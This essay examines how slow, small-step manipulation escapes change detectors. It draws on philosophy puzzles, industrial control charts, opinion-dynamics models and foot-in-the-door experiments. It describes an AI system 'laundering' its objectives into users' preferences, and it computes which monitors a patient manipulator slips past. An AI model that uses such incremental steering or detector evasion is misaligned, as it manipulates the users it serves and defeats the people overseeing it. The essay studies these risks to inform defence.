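# Slow manipulation: how small steps change what people want without setting off a change detector

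## Why a sudden change of values looks like a warning sign, and why small steps avoid it

Slow manipulation is influence that changes what a person wants through many small steps, each too small to alarm the person or anyone nearby. Some salespeople use it, as do cult recruiters, people who groom children, and partners who practise coercive control. AI safety researchers have recently begun to ask whether software could do the same to its users, even if nobody intends it. An obvious safeguard is to watch for a sudden change in what a person wants. Small steps get past that safeguard, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of how people make choices.

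The fields that study this problem use different words for it, so this section defines three terms. A *preference shift* is a lasting change in what a person wants, values or judges acceptable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, so habits and gut reactions count as well as stated opinions. *Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting a weakness in the target's judgement; open persuasion does neither. The same paper cites a similar test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an attempt to change behaviour manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. *Drift* is a slow change made of steps too small to stand out from ordinary variation, and it can happen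 without anyone directing it.

In AI, a *principal* is the person or group whose wishes a system is meant to serve. *Abrupt-shift detection* means raising an alarm when preferences change by more than a set amount (the *change threshold*) between one observation and the next.

### Dai's two problems

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described two ways AI might corrupt human values, one of them accidental. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and an attacker can search for such inputs, called adversarial examples. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A well-meant AI system could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development would not keep up. It could offer them things that some part of their motivation cannot resist, such as stronger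 versions of today's addictive games and social media. If a user asked for a moral argument, it could produce one that is extremely persuasive but wrong. In his view, even an honest attempt to find out what people like most amounts to a search for inputs on which their judgement fails.

The other problem Dai raised is deliberate corruption of people's values. He expected a world with many AI systems, some serving rival owners and some serving nobody, where people would have a strong incentive to use their own AI to push other people's values in a convenient direction. He thought attackers would have the easier job because they can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new value or started acting to their benefit, and machine learning is good at goals that are this easy to test. A defender needs a system that can tell manipulation from useful information and discussion,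 and it is unclear how anyone would specify the difference. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also end the conversations that might improve their moral views.

Dai added that the contest favours people with simple, settled values, because they see no need for further moral development and can tell an AI to block every message that might change their minds. People who are unsure what is right have to keep listening to such messages.

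Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a person they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asked what happens when the conversation is also brainwashing. At present, no human can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes, so we have never needed laws or customs for this case.

People can use explicit reasoning to cope with environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, so Dai may have been too pessimistic about them. He granted that people feel confused when intuition and reasoning disagree, and that this confusion works as a kind of safety mechanism. But he doubted that it would hold under heavy pressure, because intuition and reasoning can both err in the same direction (as in motivated thinking), and because one can be confident enough to override the other. The mechanism also depends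 on a clash that the person can feel, and a small enough step may not produce one, though Dai did not press this point.

Most of Dai's examples involve influence that is fast or overwhelming. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes slow influence. It favours AI systems that learn what each user wants, but concedes that such a system might gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. In what it calls "preference laundering", the system's objectives become the user's own preferences over a long interaction, and the system then appears to be doing only what the user asks.

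### Why a jump is suspicious

An AI system that serves a principal over months or years needs a running estimate of what that principal wants. Suppose the estimate has hardly moved for two years, and then the principal suddenly asks for help emptying a savings account and cutting off contact with a sister. The principal's values may really have changed, but the principal may also be ill, a fraudster may be on the phone, or someone else may be typing. Relatives and doctors reason the same way when a personality changes overnight, and the popular picture of cult conversion as a sudden event follows the same logic.

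Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system scores one attitude every week on a scale from 0 to 100. People left to themselves move by more than 10 points in one week out of 1,000, and people under crude pressure do so in one week out of 10. A jump of that size is then 100 times as likely under crude pressure, so seeing one multiplies the odds of such pressure by 100. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 before the jump, they are now 1 to 100. That is enough reason to ask the principal about the change but not to overrule them, since an honest change of mind is still much more likely.

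People often shift by one point on their own, so a one-point shift is about equally likely whether or not someone is manipulating them. Seeing one therefore barely changes the odds that manipulation is happening. A patient manipulator can cause a shift of this size every week, and each one will be just as uninformative.

A detector that compares each step only with the previous one limits how fast a person's preferences can be shifted, but not how far. After *n* steps of size *d* in the same direction, the total shift is *nd*, but each comparison shows a change of only *d*. As long as *d* stays below the threshold *T*, no alarm goes off, however large *n* becomes. On a 100-point scale, one point a week for a year adds up to a shift of 52 points, but the largest recorded change is 1 point. With a threshold of 10, a manipulator could take weekly steps of 9 points and shift someone's preferences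 by 54 points in six weeks.

Lowering *T* helps only down to the level of ordinary week-to-week variation, below which the alarm sounds constantly. Comparing each score with a *fixed baseline*, a record from one past date, works better in theory. In the one-point-a-week case, the gap from the January score passes 10 in the eleventh week. Statisticians have also built detectors that use the direction of the steps. Fifty-two one-point steps in random directions typically leave a person about seven points from the start (the square root of 52), while 52 steps in the same direction leave them 52 points away. But none of these methods shows why the person changed, and a year of serious study also moves people in one direction.

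### The self-torturer: agreeing to every step with the same values throughout

The arithmetic explains how an observer misses the change, but not why the person whose values are changing would go along with it when they could presumably object at any point. A puzzle about pain and money gives one answer.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay put or advance by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and would gladly return all of it to have the device turned off. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes the terms in full.

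At every setting, the self-torturer has a good reason to advance, because he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. If he acts on that reason each time, he will ruin his life in a little over 19 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) stresses that his preferences stay the same from start to finish. They form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one before, up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought this was ordinary and wrote that "most of us are like him in one way or another". He gave the example of people who like to eat but also care how they look, for whom one more bite never makes the difference.

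At the start of each week, Quinn lets the man try any settings he likes and compare them before the dial returns to where it was. At setting 400, he can compare it with setting 0 and feel exactly how far he has come. This fixed baseline doesn't stop him from continuing, because he is only choosing between 400 and 401. Catching slow change may therefore not be enough to stop it, since a person can know the total and still have no reason to refuse the next step.

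Philosophers disagree about where he goes wrong. The usual answer is that he should decide at the outset where to stop, and keep to that. Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds a person who foresaw all the relevant facts, including the later temptation. White objects that this faults only people who made a plan. A man who vaguely assumed he would stop in time, and never did, has plainly blundered even though he broke no plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose reply White discusses, locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. The man's goal of a fairly painless life is vague, so no single step defeats it, but he is certain to fail if he never stops. They think each choice may be reasonable even though the pattern is irrational. White proposes judging each choice by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the beginning, whether or not the man adopted it.

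If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a case of slow manipulation may contain no particular step at which the victim should have said no. White's view is a little more hopeful because it lets an investigator judge each step, though only by what a sensible person would have settled on before the first one.

### Gandhi's pills: when the judge changes too

The self-torturer keeps his values, but in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes steps that change the values themselves. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. Someone then offers him $1 million for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts, because with 99% of his pacifism he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and the money could save lives, and then he gets the same offer again.

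The original Gandhi might settle for five pills and $5 million, believing he can still trust himself at 95%. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. Suppose every version accepts a successor up to 5% more murderous than himself. The original aims for 95%, the man at 95% aims for 90%, and the series ends with a Gandhi who kills people on the streets of Delhi.

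This is a *moving baseline*, a reference that follows the drift, and here the baseline is the person's own current values. The most natural check, asking people whether they are happy with how they are changing, therefore stops working. Gandhi would sincerely say yes at every stage. Unlike the self-torturer, who knows at setting 900 that he is in pain, a Gandhi who has changed enough has no complaint.

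Alexander's remedy is to fix a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills or, if he did not trust his own word, give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he took a sixth. The number five works as a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an arbitrary point that matters because everyone treats it as the dividing line. Gandhi has to set the limit early, because the 95% Gandhi would be just as keen to draw a line at 90%. Alexander also gives the everyday example of a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth having, so he does better to see the choice as one between stopping then and playing all night.

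The friend is perhaps the most useful part of the remedy, because the friend has taken no pills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an older version, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens and tells them to ignore whatever he asks for later. But the self-torturer has read the terms, Gandhi understands what the pills do, and Odysseus knows about the song. Manipulators usually hide their aim, so their targets seldom foresee the change clearly enough to set a limit against it. A limit set in advance will protect them only if it is general and adopted before they know who will test it, or if someone else enforces it for them.

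### Slow change that nobody should prevent

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) applies the Gandhi story to an AI system that tries to work out what a man would want if he were more the person he wished to be. The man wishes to be more altruistic, so the system takes him through successive versions of himself, and by the seventh his values look absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed this way of extrapolating people's wishes, imagined showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" had never meant anything definite, and another chose the last, as the only one that was outright wrong.

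Other readers doubted that the starting point deserved so much protection. One imagined children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and try to solve "the problem of growing up". Another considered a rule that the system never gives people values they find objectionable now. He thought the rule would be safe in a sense, but that under it a committed racist would stay one for good. He suggested a compromise that allows only two or three steps away from the present self and lets the person change that number later. This keeps Alexander's fence but leaves some room to grow inside it, and somebody has to decide how large one step may be.

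The objection applies to real life as well as thought experiments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways preferences change, and most of these are slow. Education takes years, and people gradually become more cautious or more forgiving as they age. An honest rethinking of religion or politics can take a decade and change someone's values more than many cults would. Measured by step size and total distance, such a change may be identical to a successful manipulation. A detector strict enough to catch all slow manipulation would therefore also flag many ordinary changes, and an AI system that acted on those flags would keep people from changing. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* counts this as a failure in its own right, because AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate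 ones.

Another way to judge a change of values is by how it came about, with less weight on its size. Franklin and colleagues use the term *preference-change preferences* for people's preferences about how their wants are formed. Many people would accept coming to love a kind of music by listening to it, but would resent acquiring the same love through a technique that worked without their awareness. Asking whether the person would accept the method fits common intuition, and it explains why education and indoctrination can differ even when they lead to the same values. This test is harder to apply, because it requires knowing what happened at each stage, which a manipulator has reason to conceal. It also relies on the person's view of which methods are acceptable, and that view is itself a preference that small steps can change.

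## Control charts: a detector that misses slow drift, and how statisticians repaired it

Factories dealt with slow drift long before anyone asked whether software might change what people want. A machine that cuts bolts never cuts two to exactly the same length, so an inspector must tell a fault from ordinary scatter. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, introduced the control chart for this purpose in 1924. It caught sudden faults well but often missed small ones, and later statisticians worked out how to repair it. They also calculated how long each kind of chart takes to raise an alarm, so their work shows fairly exactly how well a detector can catch small steps.

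An inspector using Shewhart's chart plots each reading against a target and draws a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures how scattered the readings are, and about two-thirds of them normally fall within one standard deviation of the average. When a machine is sound, 0.27% of readings, or about one in 370, fall outside the limits by chance, according to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010).

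This is better than comparing each reading with the one before, because the target stays fixed. But the inspector judges every reading alone. Suppose a worn blade makes all the bolts one standard deviation too long. A bolt then crosses the limit only if chance adds another two standard deviations, which happens about once in 44 readings. Most of the earlier bolts were also a little too long, but the inspector doesn't use that information.

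### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total. His rule is a *cumulative detector*, meaning one that adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm on the total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*.

Here *x*ₜ is the reading at time *t*, and *m* is the value it should have if nothing is wrong. *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero, and *S*ₜ₋₁ is the total one reading earlier. *k* is an allowance subtracted from each deviation before it is added to the total, and *h* is the level at which the alarm sounds. The "max" keeps the total from falling below zero.

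Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, explains why the rule needs both the allowance and the floor. A plain sum of random deviations wanders further from zero over time even when the machine is sound. The allowance pulls the sum back down, so only a persistent excess larger than *k* can raise it. Without the floor, the sum could become very negative during a long quiet spell, and a real fault would go unnoticed until it had offset that deficit. The best *k* for catching a shift of a given size is half that size, so inspectors set *k* at 0.5 to catch shifts of one standard deviation. The formula above catches only upward shifts, so in practice inspectors also run a mirrored version for downward ones.

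S. W. Roberts offered a different repair in 1959, a weighted average of all the readings so far:

*Z*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁.

The newest reading gets a weight λ, between 0 and 1, and older readings get steadily smaller weights. With λ at 0.25, last week's reading counts three-quarters as much as this week's. Averaging smooths out most of the scatter, so the inspector can draw the limits much closer to the target, at 1.13 standard deviations instead of three when λ is 0.25.

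Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, tried the charts on the same 19 simulated readings, ten on target and nine from a process that had shifted up by about one standard deviation. Page's rule and Roberts's average both raised an alarm at the sixth reading after the shift, but Shewhart's chart never did.

One short series proves little, so statisticians compare charts by *average run length*, the average number of readings until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Lucas and Saccucci calculated these figures for a shift that happens at once and then stays:

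| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart (limit 3.09) | Cumulative (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 500 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 374 | 139 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

To detect a shift of half a standard deviation, Page's rule needs 38 readings and Shewhart's chart needs 201, although the two give false alarms about equally often. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, gives a somewhat shorter wait of 155 readings for Shewhart's chart with its usual limit of 3. Shewhart's chart, the oldest, is the fastest at detecting very large shifts, so many inspectors run two kinds of chart together.

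Page's repair and Roberts's work about equally well. Statisticians have tried to improve on both, for instance by adding an alarm for several suspicious totals in a row. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared some of these additions in 100 million simulated runs and found no convincing reason to abandon the plain cumulative chart with *k* at 0.5.

### Fifty weeks of drift

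The table describes a single lasting jump, but a manipulator who works in small steps produces a steady drift. Suppose a system scores one of a person's attitudes every week. The scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a long earlier record gives the person's usual score, *m*. Somebody then pushes the attitude up by 0.1 a week for 50 weeks. If one standard deviation is four points on a 100-point scale, the attitude moves 0.4 points a week and 20 points in all.

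A rule that compares each week's score with the previous week's is almost useless here. The difference between the two scores contains the noise of both weeks, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41, and a limit of three standard deviations is 4.24. The difference crosses that limit in 0.270% of weeks without the drift and 0.277% with it. Over the 49 comparisons, the chance of at least one alarm is about one in eight in both cases.

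A fixed baseline does far better. In week *t* the score centres on *m* + 0.1*t*, so noise has to add only 3 − 0.1*t* to cross a limit of 3. The chance of this is 2.3% in week 10 and 13.6% in week 19. Multiplying the weekly chances of no alarm gives a 53% chance of none through week 18 and 46% through week 19. The median alarm therefore comes in week 19, when the person has moved 1.9 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm by week 30 is above 99%.

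Page's rule, with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, is a few weeks faster. Without noise, the weekly deviation doesn't exceed the allowance until week 6, so the total stays at zero through week 5. It then runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8, 3.6, 4.5, and reaches 5.5 in week 15, which sets off the alarm. Roberts's average, with λ at 0.25, also crosses its limit in week 15 without noise. Real noise usually brings both alarms forward by a week or two, because one high score is enough to push a total or average that is already close to its limit over it.

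An investigator can also use Page's total to estimate when a change began. Bourazas notes that the best guess is the reading just after the total last stood at zero. In this example that would be week 6, five weeks too late, because the drift first had to exceed the allowance. Anyone looking for the cause of a slow change should therefore search some way before the estimated date.

Page's rule has a smaller advantage over Shewhart's chart here than in the table, because a drift that never stops soon grows large enough for any detector with a fixed baseline to catch. The rule is most useful against a manipulator who moves someone by one standard deviation and then stops.

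If the baseline moves, each score is compared with the average of the previous ten weeks. Those weeks are 5.5 weeks back on average, so the baseline trails the drift by 5.5 × 0.1, or 0.55 standard deviations. The gap is the same in week 50 as in week 11, even though by week 50 the person is five standard deviations from where they began, so later scores are no more likely to set off the alarm than earlier ones. With a limit of 3, the alarm sounds in about 1% of weeks, compared with 0.4% when there is no drift. Over weeks 11 to 50, the chance of at least one alarm is roughly one in three, against one in six without drift.

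### What patience can gain

Someone who knows every number in a fixed-baseline rule still gains nothing by moving slowly. The rule measures distance from *m*, however long it took to cover, so it limits the total movement. Without noise, that limit is three standard deviations under Shewhart's rule. Under Page's rule it is only *k*, or half a standard deviation, because any lasting shift larger than that adds to the total every week until the alarm sounds. With noise, even smaller shifts are a little risky. In Lucas and Saccucci's table, a lasting shift of 0.25 standard deviations cuts the average wait for an alarm from 465 readings to 139.

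These caps are proportional to the scatter in a person's own answers. Someone whose weekly answers vary by four points can be moved about two points permanently without much risk of an alarm, and someone whose answers vary by twelve can be moved six. A detector therefore gives the least protection to people whose expressed wishes already vary the most, and some of those people may need it most.

A moving baseline limits how fast something can drift undetected, but not how far. An average of the last *w* weeks trails a steady drift of *d* a week by *d*(*w* + 1)/2. This gap doesn't grow over time, so a drift that lasts twice as long moves twice as far with no greater chance of detection in any given week. A longer window helps only because it is closer to a fixed baseline. An average over 50 weeks, for example, would trail a drift of 0.1 a week by 2.55, close to the limit of 3.

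Roberts compared his weighted average with a fixed target, which makes it a sensitive detector of drift. Lucas and Saccucci point out that the average can also be treated as a forecast of the next reading. A monitor that compared each new reading with that forecast would have a moving baseline. At λ = 0.25, the forecast trails a drift of 0.1 a week by only 0.4. An AI system that checks new requests against an up-to-date estimate of what a user wants also has a moving baseline, even if its designers never meant to build a drift detector. Proposals to cap an AI system's total influence on a person also depend on whether the baseline is fixed or moving.

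### Honest change sets off the same alarm

In a factory, *m* is the bolt length given in the engineering drawing, and everyone agrees the bolts should stay that length. No such standard exists for what a person should want, so the repaired charts flag honest change as readily as manipulation.

Suppose a monitor with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5 follows 10,000 people for a year. A manipulator moves one of them by one standard deviation, and 100 others change their minds by the same amount for their own reasons. The monitor will probably flag all 101, typically within about ten weeks. It will also produce roughly 1,100 false alarms, because noise triggers one for each person every 465 weeks on average. So about one alarm in 1,200 concerns manipulation.

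Most of the noise alarms can be removed without delaying detection much. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, raising *h* from 5 to 8 would cut them from 1,100 to about 54 a year and lengthen the average wait for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 weeks to 16. In the drift example, the alarm would come in week 18 instead of week 15. But the chart would still flag the 100 people who changed their own minds, and no value of *h* would distinguish them from the one who was manipulated.

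People are also harder to monitor than bolts because a low mood or a new enthusiasm lasts for a while, so a high score one week makes a high score the next week more likely. The published run lengths assume that readings are independent. In Bourazas's example, a cumulative chart designed to give a false alarm once in 200 readings gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and chart the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes the chart less sensitive, because at a correlation of 0.5 a lasting shift of one point leaves an average error of only half a point.

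A fixed baseline also goes out of date. Most people's tastes at 40 would set off an alarm if compared with a record from when they were 20, so somebody has to renew the record now and then. The natural time is after an alarm, once the person has looked at the change and approved of it. But each renewal lets their tastes shift just as far again before the next alarm, so a series of approved renewals is a moving baseline with long steps. Scott Alexander's Gandhi, who sincerely approves of each pill, would approve each renewal too. Keeping the oldest record alongside the current one at least lets a monitor measure the total change.

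### When small steps are the only ones that work

So far the manipulator has taken small steps to avoid setting off a detector. *Bounded confidence*, a well-known model of how opinions spread, suggests a reason to take them even if nobody is watching. In this model, an opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and people consider only opinions within a certain distance of their own. This distance, called their tolerance, is the same for everyone. At each stage, each person adopts the average of all the opinions within their tolerance, including their own.

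*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) adds one strategic agent, who can state any opinion at each stage, whether or not he holds it. The others take his statements at face value. In what the paper calls the campaign problem, he tries to get as many people as possible inside a target range of opinions by the end of the campaign.

For example, a listener has an opinion of 0.1 and ignores any view more than 0.15 from her own, and a campaigner wants to move her near 0.5. Repeating 0.5 to her has no effect. If he states 0.25, which is just within her tolerance, she averages it with her own opinion and moves to 0.175. If he stays the same distance ahead of her, she moves to 0.25, then 0.325, then 0.4. On a 100-point scale, she has moved 30 points in steps of 7.5, and a detector with a change threshold of 10 points flags none of them. The campaigner did not need to know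 about the detector, because the listener's tolerance kept the steps below its threshold.

The steps in this example are as large as her tolerance permits. Hegselmann and colleagues found the same pattern in the best campaigns they could compute: the early moves always lay exactly at the edge of some voter's tolerance. This is because a listener hardly moves toward an opinion close to her own and ignores one outside her tolerance. If real influence works like this, a manipulator has reason to take the largest steps the target will accept, and a detector should be designed to catch steps of about that size.

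Other people slow the process. If ten others share the listener's opinion and she weighs all the opinions equally, the campaigner's is one of twelve. Each stage then moves the group by 0.0125, a sixth of the step she took alone.

For comparison, the researchers also ran an older model in which everyone gives some weight to every opinion, however distant. In that model, the campaigner can bring everyone as close as he likes to the view he wants them to adopt by stating it repeatedly, so small steps give him no advantage. Small steps matter under bounded confidence because people dismiss the distant view when they hear it openly.

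Steering a whole group was surprisingly hard. The test case had eleven voters, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.15 and a target range from 0.375 to 0.625. Three voters start inside the range. The best six-stage campaign ends with six voters in the range, and a ten-stage campaign can bring in all eleven. The researchers did not find the optimum for seven, eight or nine stages, and the best result they found was eight voters.

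They could find no pattern in the winning campaigns, and adding one more stage could require a completely new plan. In one randomly generated case, the campaigner could win five voters in two stages but only three voters in three stages, because the voters kept influencing one another. An early plan that seemed to win ten voters won only four after they removed tiny rounding errors from the calculation. A real campaigner, who knows people's opinions and tolerances only roughly, would presumably do worse than the computer. These difficulties don't protect the lone listener in the simple example, whose position is easy to read and who has nobody else to listen to.

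Hegselmann and colleagues considered whether they should publish such work. They argued that professional disinformation agencies already have this kind of expertise, that public knowledge of it helps people protect themselves, and that a campaign for measles vaccination faces the same mathematical problem. They also discussed a moral limit that would let a campaigner state only opinions within a set distance of his own. They doubted anyone would want that distance to be zero, because people often argue from a premise they don't share in order to bring someone closer to what they think is true.

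A good teacher also starts from what the pupil already accepts, but she can tell the pupil where the course is heading. The campaigner in the model pretends to hold each opinion he states, so only his influence counts as manipulation.

It is uncertain how far the model applies to real people. The researchers call it an artificial society and warn against drawing conclusions about real campaigns directly from the mathematics. Nobody measured the tolerance of 0.15 in actual voters. The researchers chose the values in the test case during a research seminar because the values looked simple and they expected to solve the problem quickly.

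## The foot-in-the-door experiments: what a small first request does to a larger one

In the bounded-confidence model, each small step makes the next one possible. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people since 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on householders in California. Strangers made a small request and, some days later, a much larger one. This became known as the foot-in-the-door technique, after the salesman who only needs the door opened a little.

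### A survey about soap and an ugly road sign

For the first experiment, Freedman and Fraser picked 156 women in Palo Alto at random from the telephone directory. A man claiming to be from the "California Consumers' Group" rang some of them and asked if they would answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later the women got a call with a far bigger request, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, gives the results:

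| First call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer the survey, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer the survey, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the group and its survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

These percentages fit groups of 36 women, which would mean that 19 agreed in the top row and 8 in the bottom one.

Only about two-thirds of the women who received the small request agreed to it, and nobody who refused it later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser included the refusers when they reported that 52.8% accepted the visit. Among the women who answered the survey, the rate must have been roughly 79%, but the published figure is fairer. Women who will answer a stranger's survey are probably more obliging than women who won't, so dropping the refusers would have meant comparing the more obliging women with a group that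 included both kinds.

The more famous experiment involved 105 women and seven men. Researchers asked some of them to put a three-inch sign in a window, either for safe driving or with the words "Keep California Beautiful". They asked others to sign a petition on one of the same two subjects, and did not visit a control group. Two weeks later a different researcher, who did not know which households had received which request, asked everyone to accept a road-safety sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign was badly lettered and big enough to hide most of the front of the house. Of those who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those who had received one of the other three requests and under 20% of the control group.

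The 47% result is the more surprising one. A petition about scenery seems to have made people more willing to accept a road-safety sign from someone they had never met. Neither gratitude to the first visitor nor a new interest in road safety can explain that.

Both experiments followed a small request with a much larger one. A monitor that compared each request with the one before would have flagged the jump from a three-inch sign to one that hides a house. The neighbours would have noticed the large sign too, but they probably wouldn't have connected it with a petition from two weeks earlier. These experiments suggest that one small step can be enough to prepare a person for a large one.

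Of every 100 people in the most successful group, 76 accepted the big sign, but up to 20 of those would probably have accepted it without the small request. That figure comes from the control group, which supplied a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of what people would have done without the influence in question. Comparing the two groups shows that the small request changed many answers, but even Freedman and Fraser could not have said which households it had won over.

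### Why one yes might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser suspected that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. A woman who has put a card in her window may start to think of herself as someone who supports good causes. At about the same time, the psychologist Daryl Bem was developing a general theory of this kind, called *self-perception theory*. It holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly from what they do, as an observer would, especially when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. Someone who acts for money learns little about her own attitudes, because the money explains the act.

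Another explanation doesn't depend on such a discovery. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, define commitments as acts that bind people to future behaviour. They attribute the effect to people's desire to stay consistent with their self-concept, values, past behaviour and the way they present themselves. On this view, the woman with the card may know that she doesn't care much about road safety, but she would feel awkward saying no after saying yes once.

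The two accounts are hard to separate because they often predict the same thing. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a study of people who wore a ribbon in support of blood donation, reviews the conditions under which a small act commits someone to more. People must feel free to refuse and have no reason for the act other than goodwill. Bem's theory would require much the same conditions.

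The accounts make different predictions about what happens after a refusal. According to self-perception theory, people judge themselves by their actions, so those who refuse a request should see themselves as less helpful and be less willing to agree to the next one, even from someone else. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested this by telephone. They asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which hardly anyone would refuse, and 32 other people to answer 50, which hardly anyone would accept. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. The people who had received the easy request agreed more often than a control group, and those who had received the hard one agreed less often, as the theory predicts.

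Doing something should also teach people more about themselves than promising to do it. The soap survey fits this prediction: 52.8% of the women who were asked the survey questions accepted the visit, compared with 33.3% of those who were asked to take the survey but never given the questions. But with 36 women in each group, that is a difference of seven women, which could easily be chance.

Personality differences can also help tell the accounts apart. If a wish for consistency drives the effect, the effect should be strongest in people who care about being consistent. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, cite earlier work that found this. They also describe a reverse effect, in which agreeing to the small request makes people more likely to refuse the large one. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*,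 asked students to sign a letter urging the president to help homeless people. A few days later, a caller asked them to help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared among students who had a clear idea of who they were. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Bem's theory, which would predict the effect in people whose self-image is vague. Perhaps a small act guides later behaviour only if the person has a settled self-image to fit it into.

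Jerry Burger reviewed the literature in 1999 and concluded that no single mechanism explains the foot-in-the-door effect. He thought that self-perception, commitment and the wish for consistency can all raise compliance, while reactance, the resentment people feel when pressed, can lower it. The outcome depends on which of these a particular pair of requests triggers, so the technique can work in one study and backfire in the next. Dolinski (2009) later reported results that he considered a serious challenge to the self-perception account, whereas Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, argues that changes in self-image may well produce the later compliance. She also thinks there may be two separate foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms.

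Burger's view seems the most plausible, although it can fit almost any result because it includes forces that make people more likely to comply and forces that make them less likely to. It also means that an observer cannot predict from a small request alone whether the person will be easier or harder to persuade next time.

### A smaller effect than the textbooks suggest

In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled studies of the foot-in-the-door effect. They called it replicable but weak, and nearly half of the studies found either no effect or the opposite effect.

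The largest recent synthesis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), combined 217 results from experiments in which 31,242 people began by doing, recalling or imagining something good. Good behaviour reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, such as volunteering or giving to charity. The effect in those studies was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59).

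By a standard conversion from effect sizes to percentages, an effect of 0.44 would raise agreement from 22%, the control rate in the soap experiment, to about 39%. Freedman and Fraser's effects were much larger, at about 0.75 for the household visit and at least 1.4 for the best group in the sign experiment.

Ferguson and colleagues were studying moral behaviour, so they left out experiments with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the technique works for salespeople, and it would be a mistake to conclude that it works only for good causes. It does show that a good deed by itself doesn't reliably make people more generous afterwards. When the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating, people who had started with a good deed were a little more likely to do it (0.25 standard deviations), a pattern known as moral licensing.

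Exact replications of the original experiment have produced weaker results. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products study in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and overall compliance had fallen. They add that no later study has found an effect as large as the one in the 1966 studies.

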